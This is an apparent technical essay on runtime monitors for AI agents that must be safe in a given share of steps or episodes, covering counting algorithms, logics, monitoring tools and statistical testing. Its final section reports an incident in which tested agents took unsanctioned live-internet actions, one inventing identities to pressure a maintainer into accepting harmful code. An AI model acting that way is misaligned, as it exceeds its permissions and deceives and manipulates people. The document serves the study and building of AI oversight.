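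More generally, let R be the smallest number of safe steps that meets the requirement in an episode of n steps. The monitor can give a final verdict of violation at the (n − R + 1)th unsafe step, or of satisfaction at the Rth safe step. One of the two must occur by step n. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025), which studies requirements with time limits, similarly strengthens monitorability by limiting the number of events before a conclusive verdict.

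With a high threshold, a monitor can detect failure much earlier than it can confirm success. If at least 95% of the steps in a 20-step episode must meet the requirement, two violations are enough for failure, so the monitor can give that verdict as early as step 2. It can't confirm success before step 19.

The software often sets only a maximum length, and the agent may stop sooner. With a maximum of 25 steps and a requirement that at least 80% of steps be safe, "violated" is final at the sixth unsafe step and "satisfied" at the twentieth safe one. The example trace reaches neither, so the monitor can give a final verdict only when the agent stops after step 20.

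| Reading at 80% | "Violated" becomes final | "Satisfied" becomes final | The 20-step trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prefix, length unknown | When the running share first drops below 80% | At the end | Violated at step 4 |
| Every window of 5, length unknown | When a complete window has two unsafe steps | At the end | Violated at step 13 |
| Finished trace, length unknown | At the end | At the end | Satisfied when the agent stops |
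| Finished trace, 20 steps | At the fifth unsafe step | At the sixteenth safe step | Satisfied at step 19 |
| Long run | Never | Never | Undecided |

### A logic for series of known length

In the frequency logic of Antonelli and colleagues, each model has a fixed number n of positions, a target frequency for every possible outcome, and a record of the actual outcomes. Two of its operators describe what has happened by step m:

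- □_q φ holds if φ held in at least a share q of the first m steps: (number of steps with φ) / m ≥ q.
- ⊙_q φ divides the same count by the length of the whole series: (number of steps with φ) / n ≥ q.

If four coin tosses come up heads, heads, tails, heads, the share of heads among the tosses so far is 1, 1, 2/3 and then 3/4. Dividing the number of heads so far by all four tosses instead gives 1/4, 1/2, 1/2 and 3/4. The first share can rise or fall, but the second never falls because it is the lowest share of heads the full series can still end with.

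This makes ⊙ the right operator for final verdicts. In the 20-step episode, ⊙_0.8 safe first becomes true at step 19, when "satisfied" becomes final. The formula for a final violation is ⊙_0.25 unsafe, since five unsafe steps are 25% of 20. While both formulas are false, the verdict is undecided. The □ operator suits the prefix reading, written G □_0.8 safe. □ includes the current step, so unlike past majority it needs no end marker.

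The logic also has a test of whether a partial series can still reach its target. For each outcome, let l be the number of times it has occurred so far and r the number of times the target requires. The target is still reachable exactly when, for every outcome,

l ≤ r and r − l ≤ n − m.

The target can still be met only if no outcome has already occurred too often and enough steps remain for each outcome to reach its required number. Suppose the target is half heads in four tosses. If the first two tosses are tails, the target can still be met, because the last two can both be heads. A third tail makes failure certain with one toss left.

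Three more operators refer to the target. One (⋆) gives the target share of an outcome. Another (■) gives the partial shares that are compatible with the target. For example, after three of the four tosses, the share of heads may be one third or two thirds. The third (▷) gives the probability of the next outcome, assuming the series will meet the target. After two tails, the probability of heads under this assumption is 1, although a fair coin still has only a 1/4 chance of landing heads on both remaining tosses.

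The target is an exact frequency, which is awkward for safety because meeting it can require an unsafe step. After step 19 of the example trace, the agent has taken 16 safe steps and three unsafe ones, so step 20 would have to be unsafe for the trace to end at exactly 80%. A requirement of "at least 80%" needs only the second condition, applied to safe steps. This condition becomes 16 − l ≤ 20 − m, which means that at most four steps so far have been unsafe.

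Antonelli and colleagues leave model checking and a proof system for future work. The fixed length rules out undecidability, but how much computation it takes to check formulas is still an open question.

### What to report while the verdict is open

The simplest answer is to report the running share. *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring* (2021) gives a general framework for such outputs. A monitor assigns a value to every finite trace, and the lim inf or lim sup of these values is the estimate for the infinite trace. This estimate is exact for a long-run share, but the running share at any one step does not bound the long-run share.

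The steps recorded so far limit how quickly the running share of safe steps can fall. If 950 of the first 1,000 steps were safe, the share can't fall below 80% within the next 187 steps, even if all of them are unsafe. The running share describes the past accurately if the step labels are correct, but using it as a forecast also requires assuming that later steps will resemble earlier ones.

In the 20-step example, the share of safe steps after step 13 is 10/13, or 77%, so the episode appears to be failing. The agent needs six safe steps out of the remaining seven. If each is safe with probability 10/13, independently of the others, the chance of success is about 49%. All seven turn out to be safe, and the episode ends at 85%. At step 13, a monitor that is given the episode length could report "undecided, six of seven needed" without making a forecast.

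#### Graded verdicts

Mascle, Neider and colleagues (2018), in *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring*, replace the single verdict with four, using a variant called robust LTL that distinguishes degrees of violation. For the requirement "always safe", the monitor gives separate verdicts on four statements, from strongest to weakest:

1. Every step is safe.
2. From some point on, every step is safe.
3. Infinitely many steps are safe.
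4. At least one step is safe.

Each verdict is 1, 0 or "?". A trace with only safe steps so far gets ???1, and one with only unsafe steps gets 0???. Once both kinds have occurred, the output is 0??1 and never changes again, because no finite trace can settle the two middle statements. Our example trace gets 0??1 from step 4 onwards. Robust LTL grades violations, but the grades don't measure the share of steps that are unsafe. A trace with one unsafe step in a million gets the same output as a trace with one safe step in a million.

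The method needs no assumption about the future, and it never revokes a 0 or a 1. Mascle and colleagues found that all the formulas Bauer and colleagues had tested are monitorable under this semantics, but the standard is lower. A formula now counts as monitorable if, after every finite trace, at least one of the four verdicts is settled or can still be settled. "Safe infinitely often" passes because the monitor can at least report that a safe step has occurred. Its negation does not pass, so some requirements have no useful monitor even under the lower standard.

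#### Verdicts that presume

Other monitors make predictions. *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018) adds "presumably true" and "presumably false" to the three usual verdicts. Its main example is the requirement that every request eventually be granted. It compares two traces that end with an unanswered request. In one, every earlier request was granted after the same short delay, and the trace stops before that delay has passed for the last one. In the other, the last request has waited suspiciously long. Three-valued monitoring gives "undecided" for both.

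The counting method compares the current wait with earlier ones. If some earlier wait was at least as long, the verdict is "presumably true". If all earlier waits were shorter, it is "presumably false". If there were no earlier waits, the monitor makes no prediction. Suppose an agent answered one user message after two steps and another after five. When a third message has waited three steps, the verdict is "presumably true". After six steps, it changes to "presumably false".

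This assumes that the longest wait so far is a reliable upper limit for future waits. But a harder task can take longer without any fault, and an agent whose email tool has just crashed may never answer, even if the wait so far has been short. The method also predicts waits rather than percentages, so it doesn't directly help with requirements such as "in most steps".

*Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) describes a monitor that always outputs true or false with a level of confidence, even for the liveness properties on which an ordinary monitor never reaches a verdict. The method assumes that the system is a Markov chain with finitely many states, though the chain itself can be unknown. An agent fits this assumption only while its behaviour follows fixed probabilities. If the developer replaces the language model or adds a tool in the middle of a long run, the earlier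 steps come from a different chain, and the stated confidence no longer applies.

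## How is a monitor that counts built and checked?

A monitor for a share of steps needs to store only one integer if the requirement covers a finished trace or every prefix, and a short list as well if it covers a window. Making sure that the monitor counts the right events is harder. A correct counter can report 50%, 85%, 92% or 100% for the same run, depending on which events it counts.

### One integer for a running share

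Suppose that at least a/b of the steps must be safe, where a and b are whole numbers. The monitor keeps one integer D, the account balance that Decker and colleagues describe:

```
D = 0
broken = false
for each step:
    if the step is safe:  D = D + (b - a)
    else:                 D = D - a
    if D < 0:             broken = true
```

After n steps, s of them safe, D equals b·s − a·n, so D ≥ 0 exactly when s/n ≥ a/b. A finished trace passes if D ≥ 0 when the agent stops. Under the prefix reading, it passes if `broken` is still false.

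At 80%, a is 4 and b is 5. In the 20-step example, D develops as follows:

| After step | 3 | 4 | 5 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3 | −1 | 0 | 6 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 5 |
| Safe share | 3/3 | 3/4 | 4/5 | 10/11 | 10/12 | 10/13 | 12/15 | 17/20 |

D also measures how much slack the agent has. With a final balance of 5, the agent could take one more unsafe step and stay above 80%, but not two.

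D should be an integer, not a decimal fraction. Suppose a monitor for a 90% requirement adds 0.1 for each safe step and subtracts 0.9 for each unsafe one. After nine safe steps, standard floating-point arithmetic gives 0.8999999999999999 instead of 0.9. If the tenth step is unsafe, the balance falls just below zero and the monitor reports a violation, although exactly 90% of the steps were safe. If the monitor adds 1 and subtracts 9 instead, the balance is exactly 0.

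### Windows, "until" and conditions

For a window of K steps, the monitor also needs a buffer of recent labels. The usual choice is a *ring buffer*, a list of K cells in which each new entry overwrites the oldest:

```
ring = K empty cells;  D = 0;  i = 0
for each step:
    undo the change to D made by the step in ring[i], if any
    store this step's label in ring[i] and update D as before
    i = (i + 1) mod K
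    if at least K steps have occurred and D < 0:  broken = true
```

If unsafe steps are rare, the monitor can store less. When a window of K steps may contain at most u unsafe steps, where u is at least 1, the monitor stores only the step numbers of the last u unsafe steps. When another unsafe step occurs, the requirement fails if the oldest stored step is fewer than K steps back, provided that the episode lasts at least K steps. In the example with K = 5 and u = 1, the monitor first stores 4. Step 12 is allowed because it comes eight steps later, and 12 replaces 4 in storage. Step 13 comes one step after step 12, so the requirement fails. If 99.9% of the steps in a 10,000-step window must be safe, this monitor stores ten step numbers instead of 10,000 labels.

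The number of steps in a one-hour window can vary. A monitor can check whether an approval came within the last hour by storing only the time of the latest approval, but to compute an exact share of steps, it must store the time and label of every step in that hour, because each one leaves the window at a different moment.

Frequency until, φ U^(a/b) ψ, uses D again, but φ now determines whether D rises or falls:

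```
for each step:
    if ψ holds and D >= 0:  report "satisfied" and stop
    if φ holds:  D = D + (b - a)
    else:        D = D - a
```

At each step, the monitor must run its test before it updates the balance, since the operator counts only the steps before ψ. On Bollig and colleagues' trace c b a a b b with the formula a U^1/2 b, the balance before each of the first five steps is 0, −1, −2, −1 and 0. The monitor therefore skips the b at step 2, where the balance is −1, and reports "satisfied" at the b at step 5, where the balance is 0.

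For a conditional share, the monitor updates D only at steps that meet the condition. If six steps in the example are risky and three of those are unsafe, D ends at 3 − 12 = −9. One extra bit records whether any risky step has occurred, so the monitor can report the 0/0 case separately.

| Requirement | What the monitor stores |
|---|---|
| Finished trace | D |
| Every prefix | D and one bit |
| Every window of K steps | K labels, D and a position, or the last u unsafe step numbers |
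| Every hour | A time and a label for each step in the last hour |
| Frequency until | D and one bit |
| Conditional share | D and one bit |
| A separate share for each tool | One D per tool |

### When the counted formula looks ahead

All of these programs require the monitor to determine at each step whether the counted formula holds. It can do this for formulas about the past. For "this deletion came after an approval", the monitor needs one bit that records whether an approval has occurred. It can handle nested past formulas the same way, by evaluating the inner formula before the outer one.

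Formulas about the future delay the count. Suppose 95% of emails must get a reply within three steps. When an email arrives, the monitor can't yet raise or lower D, so it keeps the email on a list until a reply comes or the three steps have passed. Without a deadline, an email can stay on the list until the episode ends. If 15 of 20 emails have replies and five are still on the list, the final share for those 20 emails may be anything from 75% to 100%.

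*The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) describes MonPoly, a tool for checking event logs. MonPoly requires every future operator in a formula to have a time limit, and it delays its output until it has read the events that the formula depends on. At the end of a log, it adds a final moment far in the future, in effect assuming that nothing else happens. Open deadlines then expire, so an unanswered email counts as a failure even if the log was cut off before the reply was due.

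A specifier can often avoid the list by counting at the deadline instead. The formula "an email arrived three steps ago and no reply has come since" refers only to the past and is true once for each late email. This doesn't produce a verdict any sooner, but the monitor only has to store the last few steps. Emails that arrive within three steps of the end of the run need a separate rule.

### Which statistics are cheap to monitor?

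In *Monitoring Event Frequencies*, Ferrère, Henzinger and Kragl (2019) asked how many counters a monitor needs for different statistics. An average needs only a sum and a number of events, and known methods also compute the variance in a single pass. But to give the exact median or *mode* (the most frequent event) after every event, a monitor needs roughly as many counters as there are types of event.

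This is because any two types may later compete for the lead, so the monitor must store how far apart all the counts are. If an agent has three tools, a, b and c, the histories "aabc" and "a" are interchangeable, because the first only adds one call to every tool. With a fourth tool, d, they are no longer interchangeable, because after one call to d, tool a leads d by two calls to one in the first history but ties with it in the second. Ferrère and colleagues prove that a monitor with too few counters must fail to distinguish some such pair of histories.

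The same problem affects Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn's most-frequent-letter operator, which can be used to check whether an agent has used any other tool more often than its fact-checker. A monitor can easily keep 30 counters for an agent with 30 tools. The number of counters matters when the events are, for example, internet addresses, because the older addressing system alone has about 4.3 billion of them.

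A monitor can manage with four counters if it only has to estimate the long-run mode. Ferrère and colleagues assume that the events come from a Markov chain in which every state can reach every other. Their monitor splits the trace into blocks of increasing length and compares only two events in each block, the current favourite and a challenger. In their example, the blocks are

c, bb, aba, caab, cacaa.

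The favourite c loses to b in the second block, and b loses to a in the third. After that, a beats c twice. As the blocks grow, chance matters less, and with probability 1 the monitor eventually settles on the true mode. Two counters hold the counts for the favourite and the challenger, and the other two track the block.

The method extends to any combination of linear inequalities between event frequencies, such as "no event is 100 times as frequent as another", and still uses four counters. Its answer is guaranteed to be right only in the limit, not by any particular step, so it is unsuitable for an agent whose episodes have eight steps. For a single required share, it has no advantage over D, which is exact and needs only one counter.

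### Two families of languages that count

A specifier can write the requirement in a language from which a tool generates the monitor, instead of programming the counter by hand. The two main families of languages that support counting are temporal logics with database operators and stream languages.

Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2015), in *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations*, extended metric first-order temporal logic with operators for sums, counts and averages, modelled on the database language SQL. MonPoly implements this extension. Its user writes a formula for the violation, and the tool lists every case that matches. The following formula finds each agent g for which more than 20% of the steps in the past hour were unsafe:

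```
(n <- CNT i; g  ONCE[0,1h] (step(g) AND tp(i)))
AND
(u <- CNT i; g  ONCE[0,1h] (unsafe(g) AND tp(i)))
AND
5 * u > n
```

Here n is the number of steps that agent g took in the past hour, and u is the number of unsafe ones. An unsafe step appears in the log as both `step(g)` and `unsafe(g)`. ONCE covers the stated past period, and the `g` after the semicolon gives each agent a separate count. An agent whose first step in an hour is unsafe violates the requirement immediately, so one might add `AND n >= 20`.

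The term `tp(i)` gives each entry its position in the log. The monitor needs it to count correctly because the logic works with sets, in which identical events merge into one. In an example from Basin and colleagues, a customer withdraws 9 and 3 and later another 3. Without something to tell the two withdrawals of 3 apart, the sum is 12 instead of 15. Similarly, an agent that repeats the same unsafe call ten times would appear to have made it once.

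The formula also needs to count unsafe steps rather than safe ones. Under the semantics that Basin and colleagues define, a group without any matching events produces no result, not even a zero. If the formula used the seemingly equivalent test 5·s < 4·n, where s is the number of safe steps, an agent with no safe steps would have no value for s. The formula would then never match, and the agent would pass even though it is the worst possible case.

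In a stream language, a specification is a list of equations that compute new streams of values from the incoming ones. Lola, introduced in 2005, is an early example. The prefix reading at 80% looks roughly like this:

```
input  bool safe
output int  D := D[-1, 0] + ite(safe, 1, -4)
trigger D < 0
```

`D[-1, 0]` is the value of D at the previous step, or 0 if there was none, and `ite` means "if, then, else". The equation expresses the whole counter algorithm and shows that the monitor needs to store only one earlier value. A positive offset, such as `safe[+3, false]`, refers to the value three steps ahead, so the result is delayed until that value is available. RTLola adds real-time windows to this approach, and TeSSLa is designed for streams whose events arrive at different times.

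For a share over one agent's steps, the stream version is shorter and its memory use is easier to predict. MonPoly is better suited to a log shared by many agents and users, because it groups the counts and identifies the agent responsible. Basin and colleagues criticised Lola in 2015 because it lacked grouping, but later stream languages can create a separate stream for each agent. MonPoly's flexibility requires memory, which in the worst case grows polynomially with the length of the log. In a stress test in *Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic using Sequential Networks* (2019), MonPoly failed to scale because it stored every relevant event within the time window. However, a study with Google used MonPoly on logs with more than 26 billion events by splitting them into slices and checking these in parallel.

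### Connecting the counter to an agent

All of these monitors need a stream of events from the agent. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) presents AgenticRV, a software layer that supplies this stream. It connects to LangGraph (a framework for building agents), MCP (a protocol for tool calls) and A2A (a protocol for messages between agents).

AgenticRV turns whatever happens at these points into *canonical events*, which share a format with a source, a kind, a time and some data. A *projection* then selects the fields available to a particular monitor, and an *abstraction* converts them into the monitor's input, for example "safe" or "unsafe". Either stage can drop an event.

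According to Ferrando, a projection keeps everything the monitor needs exactly when the requirement has the same answer for any two event sequences that look the same to the monitor. Otherwise no monitor can be right about both. Suppose the requirement is that at least 80% of steps are safe, but the projection passes on only unsafe steps. A trace with three unsafe steps out of 20 meets the requirement and one with three out of 10 violates it, yet the monitor receives the same input for both.

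One of Ferrando's experiments shows how missing information can lead a monitor to make wrong decisions. An agent was allowed to publish a report about an incident only after approval for that incident. With full information, the monitors stopped all six improper reports and allowed both proper ones. When Ferrando removed the incident identifiers, one improper report got through because approval for incident A looked the same as approval for incident B. When the monitor received only the MCP events, which did not include the approvals, it blocked both proper reports.

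#### How filtering changes the share

When a monitor checks a proportion, every dropped or added event changes the denominator. The temporal monitor in Ferrando's main experiment advances once when the agent attempts a tool call and again when the call succeeds, so a blocked call produces one event and a successful call produces two. This is harmless for the ordering rules in the experiment, but it would distort a proportion calculated from those events.

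In the 20-step example, with a guard that blocks the three unsafe actions and a filter that can drop the 14 page reads, the possible shares are:

| Events that reach the monitor | Safe events | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 17 of 20 | 85% |
| Completed actions | 17 of 17 | 100% |
| Attempts and completed actions | 34 of 37 | 92% |
| Attempts, without page reads | 3 of 6 | 50% |

If the required share is 90%, two of these monitors report success and two report failure, though none has a bug. The 92% figure is the hardest to defend, because the monitor that produces it counts every successful action twice.

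Filtering also changes which steps fall into the same window. Steps 4 and 12 are eight steps apart in the full trace, but without the page reads they could be neighbours and fall into the same window of five. Ferrando gives the example of a rule that approval must be no more than six events old, where dropping diagnostic events makes an old approval look recent.

The opposite mistake is to split one step into several. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) tests monitors for agents that plan medical evacuations and military supplies. A single tool call can make several facts true at once, for example that a record has a new location and that a channel is open. If the monitor receives these facts one after another, it counts several steps instead of one and gives no error message. The paper therefore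 puts all the facts from one call at one point in the trace.

#### Attempts and completed effects

An attempt that the guard rejects should appear in the audit history but not in the record of what the agent did to the world. Ferrando keeps these two records separate, and a counting monitor can do the same by keeping one balance for attempts and another for completed actions. In the example at 80%, the first ends at 5 and the second at 17. Under the prefix reading, the attempts break the requirement permanently at step 4, even though the guard prevented any effect, while the completed actions never break it.

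If the monitor misses one unsafe step, the running total D stays too high by 4 for the rest of the run, while a ring buffer is correct again once the missing step would have left the window. AgenticRV marks a monitor as out of sync when it detects a gap in delivery. It also orders events by arrival rather than by timestamp. This ordering doesn't affect the share computed over a finished trace, but it can change the verdict for a prefix or a window.

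Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. In Ferrando's measurements, a guarded tool call took about 0.3 milliseconds without a monitor, 0.6 with one trivial monitor and 1.2 with eight.

### Checking the monitor itself

The most thorough check is a mathematical proof. For the simple counter, the proof takes two lines. The equation D = b·s − a·n holds at the start, when D, s and n are all zero. A safe step raises both s and n by 1, so the right-hand side grows by b − a, and an unsafe step raises only n, so it falls by a. The program changes D by the same amounts, so the equation holds after every step. A general engine that accepts any formula is much harder to verify. VeriMon, a successor to MonPoly, has a core algorithm proved correct with Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof. Such a proof guarantees that the algorithm evaluates the formula correctly, but the specifier may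 still have written the wrong formula, or an event may never have reached the monitor.

*Differential testing* compares two independent implementations on the same traces. Ferrando compared Reelay, an existing temporal monitor, with a separate evaluator in Python. The two implementations agreed on all 5,910 verdicts for the 1,554 possible sequences of up to four events, using six kinds of event. These sequences were too short to test the rule's six-event limit on the age of an approval, so Ferrando added 35 cases with approvals and checkpoints whose ages fell on both sides of their limits.

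A counter needs longer traces for the same reason. If at least 95% of steps must be safe, the shortest trace that contains an unsafe step and still meets the requirement has 20 steps. With two labels, there are 2,097,150 traces of up to 20 steps, and an ordinary computer can test all of them.

For the evacuation agent, Kekatos and colleagues compared their own monitor with an unmodified copy of MonPoly. On 18 traces with 32 points in time, both reported violations at the same six points. A third engine, DejaVu, found only five because the sixth violation was a missed one-hour deadline, and the version they used cannot express time limits. The comparison also exposed an error in how they exported events to the engines.

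Two implementations can still share a mistake, and hand-written tests tend to cover the cases their author had in mind. Kekatos and colleagues found one bug only when they generated traces at random. Their monitor looked up permissions under one name when the agent opened a channel and under another when it released a record directly. In the hand-written attack on that channel, nobody had granted any permission, so both lookups failed and the monitor seemed to work. In the generated traces, it refused all 33 legitimate requests of this kind.

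*Replay* runs a monitor on recorded traces. AgenticRV can send a recording through the same projections as live events, without blocking anything, so a developer can compare old and new versions of a monitor on real traffic. Replay cannot show what the agent would have done after a different verdict, and it misses any event that was not recorded. In the evacuation study, three tools could place a record in a new location without passing through the monitor's location check. If one of the three unsafe actions in the 20-step example used a tool that sends no events, the measured share would be 17/19, or 89%, instead of 85%. Kekatos and colleagues now run a test that tries to misplace a record with every tool that can place one. A counting monitor needs a similar test that calls every tool once and confirms that D changes exactly once per call.

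Finally, a few short traces catch most of the common counting errors. These are for a required share of 80%, with windows of five steps:

| Trace | Correct result | Mistake it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| No steps | Whatever the rule for 0/0 prescribes | Division by zero |
| 4 safe, 1 unsafe | Passes as a finished trace and at every prefix | "More than" instead of "at least" |
| 1 unsafe, 4 safe | Passes as a finished trace, fails at step 1 | A later recovery erases the violation |
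| 4 safe, 2 unsafe | Fails as a finished trace | The monitor skips the last step |
| 1 unsafe, 3 safe, 1 unsafe | Fails the window requirement | The window is one step too short |
| 1 unsafe, 4 safe, 1 unsafe | Passes the window requirement | The window is one step too long |

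## How is "safe in most episodes" specified and tested?

The requirement that most episodes be safe is easy to check on recorded episodes, because a program can evaluate an ordinary formula on each trace and count the failures. Showing that future episodes will meet it takes many tests. Even if no test episode fails, a tester needs 299 independent episodes for 95% confidence that at least 99% of episodes are safe, and 2,995 for the same confidence that at least 99.9% are.

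### A property of a set of traces

As before, ψ is the condition that a good episode satisfies, such as G safe. No formula about a single trace can state the requirement that at least 99% of episodes satisfy ψ. A set of traces meets a single-trace formula if every trace in it does, so removing traces can never turn a set that passes into one that fails. But a set of 99 good episodes and one bad one meets the 99% requirement, and removing the good episodes leaves a set that fails it.

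Properties of whole sets of traces are called *hyperproperties*. The conditional frequency operator described earlier can count episodes only because a log joins them into one long trace. Without such a log, a specifier can express the requirement as a probability or a count.

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) puts a probability operator in front of an ordinary temporal formula. For example, P≥0.99[G safe] holds if a run has at least a 99% probability of being safe at every step (G safe). PCTL allows only one temporal operator inside each pair of brackets, while its extension PCTL* allows any LTL formula there. A formula with a probability operator in front is true or false of a probability distribution over runs, not of any single run.

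The counting form comes from research on information leaks. *Model Checking Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2019) defines a quantitative hyperproperty as a bound on the number of traces that are related in a certain way. For example, one such property limits how many traces can have the same observable input but different observable outputs. If a program can produce only eight different outputs for an input, an observer learns at most three bits about its secret.

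HyperLTL, which extends LTL with variables for traces, can express such bounds by naming the traces one by one. To allow at most two bad traces, the formula requires that among any three bad traces, at least two are identical. The formula grows with the bound, and the running time of the standard model-checking algorithm grows exponentially or even doubly exponentially. The 2019 paper replaces this algorithm with one that counts, and *Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties Using Trace Enumeration Relations* (2020) adds a counting quantifier, #π, to the language. With M recorded episodes, our requirement becomes roughly

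#π: ¬ψ(π) ≤ 0.01 · M.

A set keeps only one copy of identical traces, so an agent that made the same two-step mistake in 50 episodes would have only one bad trace. Adding an episode number to each trace prevents this. Counting also measures risk poorly when the set contains every trace a system could produce, because a trace that almost never occurs counts as much as a common one. I would use the count for recorded episodes and the probability for predictions.

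### How many episodes does a test need?

If an agent has a 99% chance of being safe in each episode, independently of the others, the probability of n safe episodes in a row is 0.99^n, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. So if a tester runs 299 episodes and approves the agent only if all of them are safe, an agent that falls short of 99% has less than a 5% chance of being approved. This is what "95% confidence" means here. It doesn't mean that an approved agent has a 95% probability of being safe in at least 99% of episodes.

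For a required share q, the smallest n is ln 0.05 / ln q, rounded up, which is close to 3/(1 − q) when q is near 1. A test that tolerates some failures needs more episodes:

| Required share of safe episodes | No failures allowed | One allowed | Two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

A test that allows no failures often rejects good agents. An agent that is safe in 99.5% of episodes meets a 99% requirement but has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 episodes without a failure.

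When some episodes do fail, an exact interval shows which failure rates are compatible with the result. Suppose 3 of 300 episodes are unsafe. The upper end of the 95% interval is the rate u at which three or fewer failures would have a probability of only 2.5%:

Σ C(300, i) · u^i · (1 − u)^(300 − i) = 0.025, summed over i = 0 to 3.

The lower end is the rate at which three or more failures would have that probability. The interval runs from 0.2% to 2.9%, so an agent that appears safe in 99% of episodes could be failing in nearly 3%. The common normal approximation is unsuitable for rare failures. When a test finds no failures, the approximation gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the test proved the agent never fails.

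### Checking after every episode

These numbers are valid under the assumption that the tester chooses the number of episodes in advance and looks at the result once. *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes* (2024) traces this assumption to fields such as agriculture, where all the results of an experiment arrived together. Agent episodes arrive one at a time, so a tester may be tempted to compute the interval after each one and stop when it looks good, which would violate the assumption.

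Suppose a tester does this with the one-sided 95% test from the first row of the table. An agent that is unsafe in slightly more than 5% of episodes should pass less than 5% of the time. It has about a 4.8% chance of passing at episode 59, which requires no failures. If it has failed, the tester continues, and the agent can still pass at episode 93 with one failure or at episode 124 with two. By then, its chance of having passed is about 9%, and this keeps growing with more episodes. For an agent exactly on the 5% borderline, the chance eventually reaches 100%.

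The simplest fix is to plan the checks in advance and divide the 5% error allowance among them. With ten checks, each is allowed 0.5%, so an agent without failures needs 104 episodes to pass instead of 59. *SLOACI* (2025) notes that this method becomes more conservative as the number of checks grows. Clinical trials also fix their interim checks in advance, but *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) describes such restrictions as typically infeasible for online experiments. They are probably also infeasible for an agent in daily use.

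#### A test that works like a bet

Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* (SPRT) lets a tester check the results after every episode. It compares two possible rates of safe episodes, for example 95% and 99%. The tester starts with a score of 1, then multiplies it by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, after each safe episode and by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2, after each unsafe one.

If the true rate is 95%, this is a fair bet, because the stake's expected value doesn't change:

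0.95 · (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 · (0.01/0.05) = 0.99 + 0.01 = 1.

If the true rate is lower, the bet loses money on average. A gambler who starts with 1 and makes only fair or losing bets, without going into debt, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore check the stake after every episode and approve the agent once the stake reaches 20. The risk of approving an agent that is safe in 95% of episodes or fewer is then at most 5%. If the stake falls to 1/20, the tester rejects the agent.

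An agent without failures passes after 73 episodes. Each failure cancels the progress from about 39 safe episodes, and the test rejects an agent that fails in both of its first two episodes. An agent that is safe in 97% of episodes meets the 95% requirement, but it will probably fail this test because its record fits 95% slightly better than the second rate, 99%.

#### Intervals that stay valid

A *confidence sequence* gives an interval after every episode instead of a single decision. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate after any fixed number of episodes, n. With a confidence sequence, there is a 95% chance that the intervals for every n all contain the true rate. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains this difference as moving "for every n" inside the probability. The tester can therefore stop at any time, for any reason, and the guarantee still holds.

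Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, trace the idea back to at least 1967 and describe several ways to construct such sequences. One of them, the method of mixtures, extends Wald's bet by spreading the stake over many alternative rates. If we spread it evenly over all rates from 0 to 1, then after n episodes with f failures, we can exclude a safe rate p when

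(n + 1) · C(n, f) · p^(n − f) · (1 − p)^f ≤ 0.05.

With no failures, this becomes (n + 1) · p^n ≤ 0.05, and it excludes every rate up to 95% after 158 episodes.

| Method | Episodes without failure needed to support 95% |
|---|---|
| One planned check | 59 |
| Sequential test of 95% against 99% | 73 |
| Ten planned checks, error divided evenly | 104 |
| Confidence sequence, stake spread evenly | 158 |

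Howard and colleagues report that a well-chosen confidence sequence stays less than twice as wide as the usual fixed-sample interval over a very large range of sample sizes. Because widths shrink with the square root of the number of episodes, the same precision can still require up to four times as many episodes. Their simplest formula gives a wider interval. Rescaled for yes-or-no outcomes, it gives about ±6.5 percentage points after 1,000 episodes, which is too wide to distinguish 95% from 99%. The software package confseq provides a ready-made alternative for yes-or-no data, a function that *Peeking with PEAK* (2024) uses in its experiments.

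### What the numbers assume

All of these numbers depend on the episodes being labelled correctly. The simple tests also require that episodes are independent, that the agent doesn't change and that the test tasks are representative of later use.

Episodes that repeat the same task are not independent. Suppose a tester runs 30 tasks ten times each and sees no failure. If each task either always succeeds or always fails, the 300 episodes contain only 30 independent observations, which support a safe rate of 90.5% rather than the 99% that 300 independent episodes would support. In deployment, an agent's memory, shared files or accounts can also carry a problem from one episode to the next.

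The count of safe episodes should start again whenever the agent changes. A new model, prompt or tool changes the agent, and a model provider may update the model without the deployer noticing. Howard and colleagues show that a confidence sequence for the running average of each episode's safety rate remains valid even if the episodes are not independent and the rate changes. But if an agent is safe in 99% of its first 900 episodes and an update reduces this to 80% for the next 100, the average over all 1,000 is still 97.1%. A confidence sequence that correctly covers this average would not show how badly the new version behaves.

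The mix of tasks can matter even more. The agent that Dhodapkar and Pishori tested always failed at some kinds of tasks and hardly ever at debugging, so its overall failure rate depended mostly on how many tasks of each kind it received. Attackers choose their inputs deliberately, so no fixed distribution of test tasks represents them.

### A real count: 10 of 122 runs

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs. The most serious came from an agent that proposed a harmful code change to a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

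| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs (exact 95% interval) | Actions | Actions per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% (10.0–36.0%) | 17 | 39.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% (0.1–14.9%) | 2 | 5.7 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% (0–8.0%) | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% (4.0–14.6%) | 19 | 15.6 |

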